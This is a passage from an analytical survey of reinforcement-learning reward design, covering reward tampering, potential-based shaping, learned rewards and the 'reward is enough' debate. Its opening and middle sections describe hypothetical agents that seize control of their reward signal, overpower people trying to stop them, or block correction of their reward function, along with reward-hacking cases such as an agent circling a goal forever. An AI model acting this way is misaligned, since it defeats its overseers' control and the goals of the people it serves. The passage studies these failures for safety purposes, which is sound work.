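The delusion box is part of the thought experiment, whereas a real agent would have to discover for itself that it could affect its reward channel. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would. Their argument starts from an ambiguity in the agent's experience. Its rewards may depend on the state of the world that the designer cares about, or they may depend on the signal that physically arrives. As long as the equipment works as intended, all the evidence fits both hypotheses. The argument then relies on six assumptions:

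1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment, so it will consider both.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the benefits of finding out which hypothesis is right.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis about the state of the world.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably intervene in its reward, unless there is some theoretical reason why this is impossible.
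6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably defeat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the test and learn that the arriving signal is what counts. The last two imply that it will probably gain control of that signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne add that the agent would then have a reason to protect the signal against every possible disturbance. Doing so could use up resources people need to survive.

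Several of these assumptions may not hold. A designer might build in a strong bias towards the right hypothesis, or give the agent its reward function directly so that it does not have to guess. The agent may also expect to lose a great deal of reward by running the test, because people might respond by shutting it down. The fifth assumption is implausible for an agent with few actions, such as the can-collecting robot, which can only search, wait or recharge. But more useful agents generally need more ways to act, which makes the assumption more plausible for them.

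The argument also applies only to agents that plan to maximize their future reward. AIXI does so by definition, but agents trained on reward may or may not.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for designs that give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the observed reward. Exploiting a badly written rule does not count as tampering, as when the can-collecting robot used rescues to recharge because they carried no penalty.

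Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into two kinds. An agent can influence the reward function itself or the information that the function receives about the state of the world. For each kind, they ask whether tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning something the agent can bring about that would increase its observed reward. They answer with diagrams in which arrows lead from causes to effects. If no path leads from the agent's decisions through the reward function to the quantity that the agent maximizes, changing the function cannot be an instrumental goal. The diagrams can rule out such a goal but cannot prove that one exists.

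Their main example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. An ordinary agent counts whatever reward it will receive at the time:

reward counted for step t = R(state at t; reward function in force at t)

This gives the agent a reason to change the reward function. The remedy is to score future states with the function that is in force when the agent makes its plan:

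reward counted for step t = R(predicted state at t; reward function in force now)

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes how an agent could use its world model to simulate the states that different policies would lead to, and evaluate those states with its current or initial reward function. Suppose one plan ends with two diamonds in the goal area, and another ends with three rocks there and a new reward function that counts each rock as 1 instead of −1. Under the function in force at the end of each plan, the diamonds score 2 and the rocks score 3. Under the current function, the diamonds still score 2 but the rocks score −3, so the agent has nothing to gain from changing the function.

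Similarly, a reward fixed at 3 would no longer attract the can-collecting robot. Its world model would predict that it would collect no cans, and its current function would score this as 0.

This remedy moves the goal inside the agent in a stronger sense than redrawing the diagram does, because the agent needs the reward function itself and a world model to apply it to. A robot that stores only five values and learns from the rewards it receives cannot use this remedy. The agent also acts on a score it computes itself, so it no longer maximizes the "received scalar signal" of Sutton's sentence. The goal and the agent's knowledge are still easier to tell apart than in AIXI, because the world model predicts what will happen and the reward function assigns a value to it.

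The remedy can also give the agent a reason to prevent the designer from correcting its reward function. Suppose the designer realizes that the rocks are valuable and plans to make the correction tomorrow. The agent predicts that it will then fill the goal area with rocks, which its current function scores badly. Everitt and colleagues count preventing the correction as tampering too. A designer can avoid this by having the agent choose each action as if its current function would never change. The agent then has no reason to cause or prevent a correction, but it also won't prepare for one it knows is coming.

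Designers often have the agent learn its reward function from human feedback, because a good one is hard to write by hand. An agent that can influence the feedback may then steer the learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines two properties that guard against this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot steer it towards an easier reward function, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. For example, if the agent does not know whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, the process is uninfluenceable when the answer is a fact about the user that the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

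None of this protects the information that goes into the reward function. If the agent scores predicted observations, it has the same weakness as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent. Bill Hibbard proposed computing the score from the agent's model of the environment instead. An agent that expected to see diamonds only because something had altered its inputs would then give itself no credit for them. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid the problem, but notes that the agent's model has to be accurate. It adds that an agent with an inaccurate model would fail in simpler and more serious ways anyway, such as picking up a pistol it believed was a hair dryer.

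A model can predict events well and still not represent the thing the designer cares about. An agent might learn to predict how every object on the grid moves from its weight and shape alone, without distinguishing diamonds from rocks of the same weight and shape. A reward function that relies on this model could not count diamonds. A designer who puts the goal inside the agent therefore has to make sure that the agent's world model represents diamonds and continues to do so as the agent learns.

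## Whether a reward should contain knowledge of how to reach the goal

A designer usually knows something about how to reach the goal. Sutton and Barto advise keeping this knowledge out of the reward. In their view, a chess program should receive a reward only for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. Suppose a designer adds 0.25 for each captured piece to the usual rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A program that captures twelve pieces and loses gets a total of 2, while one that captures three and wins gets 1.75.

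A footnote in the textbook suggests putting such knowledge in the initial policy or initial value function instead of the reward. The designer of a chess program could give it high initial value estimates for positions in which it is a queen ahead, and it would then try to capture queens from its first game. If some of those captures turned out to lose games, learning would correct the estimates, whereas it does not correct rewards.

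A drawback of this advice is that an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may wander for a long time without ever getting a reward, which Marvin Minsky called the plateau problem in 1961. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that this tempts designers to reward subgoals.

### Choosing a reward to suit the learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the reward function itself as something to optimize. The designer has a measure of success, which they call fitness, that scores an agent's whole lifetime. The reward function is only a means to high fitness, and the optimal one is

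r* = the reward function r that maximizes E[fitness(h)]

Here h is the history produced when a given agent learns from r in an environment drawn at random from some set. The definition does not require r to resemble fitness.

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues placed an agent on a grid of four rooms, with nine squares each, for 75,000 steps. Food was in one corner and water in another, and these corners varied between environments. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry, and eating stopped hunger for one step. Drinking did not itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

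Many reward functions that took thirst into account produced higher fitness than the best one that ignored it. The best reward function overall gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty while hungry. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst had a penalty of this kind, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some reward functions made the absence of thirst so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough, which is the kind of failure the textbook warns about.

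Drinking helps in all of these environments, so the search selected a reward that encourages it. The location of the water varies between them, so each agent had to learn it and store it in its values.

A second experiment produced something like play. Food was available only in two boxes, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. Out of 54,000 reward functions, the best penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than otherwise (−0.05). With this reward the agent learned to open boxes during the first half and could eat at full speed as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening boxes led to food.

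In a 2010 follow-up, Singh and colleagues tested an agent with a faulty world model. It hunted for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the agent could see a worm only from the same square. Its model kept no record of which corridors it had already checked, and it predicted worms where the agent had found them before. The best reward function in this case was mostly a bonus for novelty:

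reward = 0.147 × (1 after eating, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action that it last tried ten steps ago therefore earns 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89. The average results over 10,000 steps were:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 for eating, otherwise 0 | 1.1 |
| always 0, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
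| mostly for novelty | 408.7 |

The agent whose reward was fitness itself did far worse than one that moved at random, because its wrong predictions kept it in one place.

The best reward function must do at least as well as the fitness-based one, which is among the candidates. The experiments show that the difference can be enormous. They do not refute the textbook's advice, because the designer of the chess program guesses which subgoals will help, whereas Singh and colleagues measured the fitness each reward function produced and could discard the failures. Measuring fitness this way requires a simulator, a way to score whole lifetimes and a great deal of computation, even for a grid of 36 squares.

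### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attributed such gains to the agent's limits. In one experiment, they let the agent see the worm from anywhere but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. If the worm is six steps away and the agent plans only three steps ahead, a reward for eating makes all its plans look equally good, so it moves at random. A novelty bonus rewards it for going somewhere it has not been lately, which tends to bring a worm within planning range sooner.

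Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mix of eating and novelty rewards at each planning depth. At depth 0 the reward made no difference, because the agent did not plan. At a depth of 8 or more the agent could find a path to any worm, and the designer's own reward of 1 per worm was already the best possible. At depths in between, the novelty bonus helped a lot, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

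The best reward therefore depends on what the agent can do, even if the designer's goal and the environment stay the same. A designer who switches to an agent that plans further ahead may have to change the reward too.

The best reward also depends on the environment. In another experiment, a dark room covered two squares that the agent could not tell apart, so its world model was unreliable there. When rewarded only for eating worms, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, and it ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. Sorg and colleagues then added a penalty for being in places where the agent's predictions had been poor, and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent walked around the outside of the room and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, close to the best possible. If the agent could tell the two squares apart, it would have little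 reason to avoid the room.

Such a reward can work in more than one environment. The reward that worked best with the dark room also did well in a world where a fan blew the agent away from the worm. There the agent got 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 under the plain reward and 81 under the best reward found for that world.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would have no use for a reward that differs from the designer's goal. Their evidence comes mostly from small worlds they built to expose a particular weakness, with bonuses and penalties they expected to help. The exception is a standard test problem in which the agent must swing up a two-jointed arm as quickly as possible. Rewarding the agent for the height of the arm's tip sped up learning at every level of detail in its value estimates except the coarsest.

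### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Few designers can test thousands of reward functions. A more common way to speed up learning is to reward some of the steps towards the goal, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Such rewards can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. They describe a 1998 study by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward forever without arriving.

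A runner on a ten-metre track can also earn more by never finishing. Suppose that each step covers one metre forwards or backwards, that reaching the finish earns 20 and ends the run, and that the discount factor γ is 0.99. The designer adds 1 for each metre gained but subtracts nothing for a metre lost. The runner can step forwards and backwards at the start line and earn 1 on every other step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. Running straight to the finish earns only about 28.

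Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to pay for progress without this side effect. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for a move from s to s':

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The discounted sum of these additions over a whole run is

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ...

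As in the instalment method, the later potentials cancel out, which leaves −Φ(s0). (This assumes that the potential is 0 wherever a run ends. In a run that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero.) The agent cannot influence the potential of its starting state, so every policy gets the same extra amount and the ranking of policies does not change.

Let the runner's potential be minus the distance to the finish, which is −10 at the start and 0 at the finish. The returns are then:

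| Behaviour | Reward at the finish only | Plus 1 per metre gained | Plus potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs to the finish | 18.27 | 27.83 | 28.27 |
| goes back and forth forever | 0 | 50.25 | 10 |

The potential-based reward adds exactly 10 to both rows. Without discounting, it would add 1 for each metre gained and subtract 1 for each metre lost.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of rewarding progress to such additions.

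In principle, a potential-based reward can contain all the knowledge needed to reach the goal. Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot uses the best policy's values as potentials, 13.79 for a high battery and 12.41 for a low one. On a low battery, the expected reward is then 0 for recharging, −0.24 for waiting and −1.12 for searching. The robot can find the right action by looking only one step ahead, and the best policy is unchanged. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, so in practice a potential is a rough guess at them, such as one based on the distance to the finish.

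Potential-based shaping puts knowledge in the reward, but it has the same effect as putting that knowledge in the initial value function, as Sutton and Barto recommend. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives only the original reward but starts with value estimates based on the potentials.

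For the same reason, potential-based rewards cannot replace the novelty bonus for the worm-hunting agent. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of these rewards fades with learning and that they leave the optimal policy unchanged. That is a drawback when an agent's limits prevent it from ever finding the optimal policy. The worm-hunting agent had to keep exploring throughout its life, and only a lasting change to its reward could make it do so.

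### Rewarding value instead of progress

Potential-based rewards reward the agent when value rises and penalize it when value falls. Rewarding the agent for as long as it stays in a valuable state is much more dangerous. Marklund and colleagues demonstrate this with an example with only three states. The goal state gives a large reward and sends the agent back to a common state, where it usually has to wait a long time. To reach the goal again, the agent has to pass through a stepping-stone state, which has a reward of −1 and where it can also choose to stay.

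Marklund and colleagues leave the other quantities as letters. Suppose that the goal is worth 1,000 and that an agent in the common state has a 1% chance per step of getting to the stepping stone. An agent that always moves on then averages about 9.8 per step, and the states compare as follows:

| State | Reward | Value, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| common state | 0 | 0 |
| stepping stone | −1 | 979 |
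| goal | 1,000 | 990 |

The stepping stone is almost as valuable as the goal because the goal is one certain step away. Now let the designer's reward function mix in a little value:

mixed reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

With β = 0.02, the stepping stone has a mixed reward of about 18.6. An agent that stays there gets this reward at every step, while one that keeps moving averages about 10 per step. The best policy for the mixed reward is therefore to stay on the stepping stone forever, but this policy averages −1 in true reward, the worst possible result. With these numbers, staying becomes the best policy once β exceeds about 0.011. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough.

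Potential-based rewards with the same values would have been harmless. Without discounting, the agent would receive 979 for arriving at the stepping stone, nothing for staying there, and −990 for returning from the goal to the common state.

Designers can mix value into a reward without meaning to. Engineers often fit a reward function to people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and a common method assumes people favour the clip with the higher total reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. If neither clip reaches the treasure, people should have no preference under this assumption. But they are likely to prefer the clip in which the robot heads towards the treasure, and the method then produces a reward function that treats heading towards it as rewarding in itself.

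Marklund and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. If people take into account the value of the state where each clip ends, and each choice is between two single moves from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward function would stay on the stepping stone.

Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues describe. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then increase the time. A reward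 function based on their sessions might reward each short success. A cured patient would produce no more of these rewards, so the AI could earn the most by never moving on to longer periods.

The theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues admit that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real reward functions. They expect problems when high-reward states are hard to revisit and some valuable low-reward states are easy to revisit. A ladder on the way to a key is an example of such a low-reward state.

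An estimated reward may be unsafe even if the exact reward would be safe. The robot's numbers, 0, −0.24 and −1.12, are called advantages, and they measure how far each action falls short of the best one. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and colleagues, who note that exact advantages preserve the optimal policy when used as rewards. But in that study's experiments, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantages.

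### Rewards in practice and in evolution

AlphaGo's designers followed the chess advice, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. *The Reward Problem* contrasts this with OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota. Its developers built the reward from many signals in the game, weighted partly by their own opinion of what mattered. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower and partly levelled off midway.

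Sony's program for the racing game Gran Turismo received a reward for its progress around the track. If an opponent was fast enough, the program would learn to follow it and collect this reward without risking a collision, so the engineers added a reward for overtaking. The engineers' trial and error was an informal version of the search that Singh and colleagues carried out by computer. *The Reward Problem* points out that even if a suitable reward exists for every goal, as the reward hypothesis implies, finding it may be intractable, and it may be so sparse that an agent never encounters it.

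In animals, natural selection shaped the reward function. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood its world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about its number of descendants. This resembles the conjecture about agents without limits. An agent without that understanding benefits from valuing eating and sex for their own sake. A taste for sugar, for example, is a good guide to what to eat where sugar is scarce, but a poor one in a supermarket.

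Evolution seems to have built in curiosity as well. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. The opportunity to explore also stays rewarding on its own, whereas a reward learned by association fades unless the association is renewed.

Homeostatic theories suggest how a body might compute some of its rewards. Quantities such as body temperature have a setpoint, and the reward is how much closer the body gets to it. With a setpoint of 37 degrees, an animal receives 1 when it warms up from 35 to 36 and -1 if it cools back down. These rewards cancel, so the animal gains nothing by getting cold in order to warm up. The setpoint contains knowledge about survival that no individual animal had to learn. But bodily needs do not explain all rewards, since hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar place instead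 of eating.

Hamidi and Deacon object that tracing rewards to setpoints, and setpoints to evolution, still leaves their origin unexplained, because evolution already requires organisms that maintain and reproduce themselves. They also argue that a drive is more like a minimum requirement than a quantity to maximize, because the body's variables have lethal limits. An animal has to stay within all of these limits at once, and doing better on one variable does not make up for crossing the limit on another.

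The first objection does not undermine the experiments of Singh and colleagues, which take fitness as given and test only which reward serves it best. It does weaken the comparison between evolution and a designer. An engineer has a goal before choosing a reward and can check the reward against it. Evolution has no goal, so a biologist who calls an animal's reward function good means only that animals with such rewards tended to leave more descendants where they lived.

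## The thesis that reward is enough for intelligence

In the worm-hunting experiments, the choice of reward determined whether an agent ate one worm or four hundred. Satinder Singh, who led that work, later wrote *Reward is enough* with Sutton and two other DeepMind researchers (Silver et al., 2021). They hypothesize that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". They also argue that the choice of reward matters much less in a richer environment, and suggest that even a very simple reward may lead to general intelligence if the environment is complex enough.

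The reward hypothesis is about what goals are, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about what produces abilities. Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the two, and neither implies the other. If every goal had a suitable reward but agents trained on reward never got beyond simple tricks, the reward hypothesis would be true and the reward-is-enough hypothesis false. If no single reward could express some goals, such as a strict priority for safety, the reward hypothesis would be false, but an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might still become a skilled navigator and negotiator in order to get more of them.

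### The argument

The argument has three steps:

1. In a rich environment, such as the natural world, an agent needs many abilities to obtain a lot of reward, even if the reward is simple.
2. An agent that does obtain a lot of reward there must therefore have those abilities.
3. A sufficiently powerful agent can learn to obtain that much reward by trial and error.

Silver and colleagues treat the claim about learning as a separate conjecture. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

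Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger. It has to recognize good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It may also have to mislead other squirrels about where the nuts are. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which needs to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, predict messes from what people say and encourage young children to make less mess. They argue that the pursuit of reward explains why an agent has each ability and why its abilities work together.

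Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will arise from rewards that are not defined in terms of those abilities. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools and eventually found a pebble-collecting company. The thesis would be trivial if the designer could reward each ability directly, since a suitable reward can make almost any behaviour optimal.

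How much intelligence an agent needs to maximize reward depends largely on its environment. The can-collecting robot's best policy is a rule with two entries, and the robot would never learn to talk, because talking brings no cans in its office. Organisms in the natural world do not always need intelligence to succeed either. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, points out that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second. Silver and colleagues could reply that they count an agent's body as part of its environment, and that a plant, given its body, has little use for planning. But a designer who wanted intelligence would then have to choose the body and surroundings carefully, even if the reward were simple.

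Glukhov also objects that the kitchen robot could maximize cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the dishes, the pets and the children. The robot would still need to perceive, move and plan to do this, so the example only weakly challenges a thesis about abilities. It does show that the robot might never learn to encourage children, and that a designer would need to build in prohibitions because, as Glukhov says, nobody would want a robot to learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

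The best evidence in the paper comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, used a different method for each, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, received a reward only for the result of the game. In Go, it discovered new openings, learned how distant battles affect each other and played safe when it was ahead. In chess, the same method produced different abilities, such as keeping the king safe. This supports the thesis for board games, which are far simpler than a squirrel's environment.

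### Knowledge as a means to reward

Silver and colleagues define knowledge as information inside the agent, such as what it uses to choose actions or predict observations. They argue that an agent has knowledge because knowledge helps it obtain reward. Some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. What else an agent needs to know depends on the life it leads. A person born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and building with ice, while a person born in Africa may need to know about lions and building with mud. No brain has room for all the knowledge that every possible life might require, so the agent has to learn the rest.

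The agent receives its reward from the environment as a special observation, rather than working it out, and learns only how to get more of it. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles may learn which beaches have the most, but nothing it learns about beaches affects whether a pebble earns a reward of 1. Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of goal may often make little difference to how intelligent an agent becomes, because many different rewards would lead to similar abilities.

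In a conversation published by AIhub, the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked Sutton why the paper did not explain how agents build world models. Sutton replied that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. An agent needs a model to get reward, so reward drives the creation of the model, but researchers still have to find out how an agent can build one.

### Whether the explanation is circular

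Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, objects that the thesis defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence as the result of maximizing reward. He compares this reasoning to that of a Molière character who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

In his conversation with Hanson, Sutton comes close to conceding that the thesis is circular when he says that a system with a general ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the claim that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles will learn to use language doesn't follow from any definition. An experiment could show it to be false, so this part of the thesis is not circular.

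Roitblat's complaint about explanations after the fact is harder to answer. If squirrels mislead each other about their nuts, one can say that this protects their food, but if they did not, one could say that it was not worth the effort. Roitblat's example is a theory that the Aztecs practised human sacrifice because they were short of meat. But they had other sources of protein, and only privileged people, who already had enough to eat, ate the victims.

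A fairer test would be to predict abilities in advance, for example that squirrels bluff less where no other animal steals their nuts. Silver and colleagues mention research showing that perception in some animals is consistent with reward maximization, but consistency is a weak test. AlphaZero is better evidence, because its designers could check what it learned and knew they had not rewarded it for good openings or for keeping its king safe.

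### What reward can select from

Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among things an agent already does. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board and a method for searching through possible moves, so it did not have to discover that players take turns or that Go stones cannot be stacked. Roitblat therefore attributes much of its success to human intelligence and sees no evidence that it could learn a game such as Monopoly.

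A reader commenting under the article replies that DeepMind's researchers do not assume a blank slate, and that survival and reproduction shaped the learning mechanisms animals inherit. Silver and colleagues allow for innate knowledge, which they say comes from evolution in animals and from design in machines. This answers the charge that they ignore it, but it also means that reward during an agent's lifetime is not enough.

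Selection can still produce new behaviour by combining old actions. Every move AlphaZero made was available to it before it started learning, but some of its opening sequences were new to experts. For this to work, the agent must sometimes earn reward on the way to a solution or find a complete solution by chance. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with ten options each, and only one sequence earns any reward. An agent that acts at random will find that sequence about once in 10^20 attempts, so in practice there is no rewarded behaviour to select. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, since one side wins every game that is not a draw.

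### One reward or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that reward can drive intelligence but deny that a single number is adequate. They agree that a single number would be enough for learning, imitation and basic language, but doubt that it can account for people's more sophisticated uses of language, such as trying to persuade a friend without losing the friend's trust.

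Part of their case is that a weighted sum cannot express some goals, a limit covered earlier. They also argue that an agent with several rewards can adapt faster when priorities change. Suppose that the can-collecting robot has a choice of two routes:

| Route | Cans | Yells | Total if a yell costs 1 | Total if a yell costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through the meeting room | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| along the corridor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

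If the robot predicts the numbers of cans and yells separately, it can switch to the corridor as soon as the penalty for a yell rises to 2. If it has learned only the totals 4 and 3, it has to try the meeting room again to find out that this route has become worse.

Silver and colleagues describe problems with several objectives as special cases and say their solutions do not usually generalize. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because a method that handles any number of rewards can also handle one.

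Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, sex and company, and even salt by itself activates taste receptors, signals related to ingestion and detectors in the blood. They argue that the chemical dopamine is not an overall reward, because the brain releases it when a reward is unexpected. One brain region may put different rewards on a common scale, but their relative values change with hunger and thirst.

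This evidence is less decisive than it looks. A single reward function can depend on the state of the body, as in Barto's diagram of the organism. In the conversation with Hanson, Sutton argues that people constantly weigh one goal against another, which suggests that they are choosing between strategies to obtain one ultimate reward. Hanson mentions experiments in which rats kept pressing a lever for food even though a bowl of free food was nearby, and takes this to show that rewards have many dimensions. Sutton answers that people value understanding the world as well as food and drink, but says this may require only one number. He calls the single number a "null hypothesis" to keep for as long as possible.

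Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones. They compare this to evolution, which they describe as optimizing only reproductive fitness, yet which produced animals with many drives. They still think designing several rewards from the start is more practical. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also considers a single-number reward inadequate for matching human complexity, but notes that other kinds of reward are hard to design.

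They also worry about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the superintelligent machine in a well-known thought experiment, which uses all available resources to make paperclips. With separate objectives, they argue, people could see which trade-off an agent had made and adjust it. An agent could also ask for help with an unfamiliar trade-off, as when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. These are reasons to prefer several rewards even if one would be enough to produce intelligence.

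### Separate training signals within one brain

Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Is Not Enough*, argues that different parts of the same brain need different training signals. In a young bird learning to sing, for example, the part of the brain that controls the song should get more reward the better the song sounds. But the part that decides whether to practise or look for food should get more reward for practising when the song sounds bad, because that is when the bird most needs practice. A single signal cannot do both jobs, and according to Byrnes, evolution gave birds two.

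Byrnes gives another example, about perception. A camper called Ned hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Suppose his whole brain then changes to make this experience less likely. Ned may become less keen on camping, which is reasonable, but he may also become less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognize a spider when he sees one. Byrnes says that brains avoid such wishful thinking by training much of their sensory processing to predict what comes next, without using reward.

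A defender can reply that a perfect reward maximizer would keep its perception accurate, because failing to see spiders would get Ned bitten. This is right about the best behaviour, but Byrnes's point is about how a brain can learn it. If one bad experience changes everything in the brain that led up to it, Ned's perception is damaged before he gets bitten for not seeing spiders. An agent may therefore need to learn about the world from a signal that doesn't depend on whether the news is good or bad.

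Byrnes also thinks that Silver and colleagues don't clearly distinguish evolution from learning within a lifetime. If evolution counts as reward maximization, then reward was obviously enough for intelligence, since people exist. If the claim is about a single reward during an animal's life, Byrnes considers it mostly false.

Byrnes anticipates the reply that an agent with several training signals is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. Silver and colleagues say that an agent may use signals other than reward, such as predictions of its observations, to obtain more reward later. Sutton's distinction between the problem and its solution supports this reading. Read this way, the thesis is easier to defend but gives an engineer little guidance on how to train each part of an agent.

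### Economics and behaviourism

Glukhov traces the thesis to two older ideas. One is *Homo economicus*, the economists' model of a person who rationally pursues wealth. Glukhov argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no personal gain, and that many criminals would earn more over their lifetimes in legal work. These examples count against the claim that people rationally pursue wealth, but a reward need not be money. The innovator's reward could include a sense of calling, but Glukhov replies that one would then have to explain why so few people feel it. The same difficulty arose with the person who picks up their litter.

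The other idea is behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Silver and colleagues distinguish their view by saying that a reinforcement learning agent can construct and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists did not deny internal states, but gave them a secondary role. Sutton tells Hanson that reinforcement learning researchers are not behaviourists in this sense, because they study the algorithms inside the mind. The thesis does resemble behaviourism, but the resemblance does not show that the thesis is false.

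Glukhov's argument about invention is easier to test. An agent could learn by trial and error how many times to repeat a message to reduce errors. But Glukhov holds that optimizing a reward could never produce an invention like error-correcting codes, which add a short summary to each block of data so that a receiver can repair damage. Later results in mathematics make such a strong claim hard to maintain. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

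### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits, and that agents will need to learn mostly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years. AlphaProof is one of their main examples.

This also affects where rewards come from. Engineers often train language models with rewards based on people's judgements of an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert might reject a good cake recipe, and the agent could then never learn that it was good. Silver and Sutton prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure results. Here, somebody would bake the cake and report how it tasted. Other possible signals include exam results, heart rate and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

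They acknowledge that an agent maximizing only one such signal would not be much use as a general assistant. They therefore propose a reward function that users can adjust. A neural network would turn the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a single number, the reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user then complained of exhaustion, the network could give less weight to steps. The agent would maximize the reward as currently defined, while a slower process would adjust the reward function to increase the user's satisfaction.

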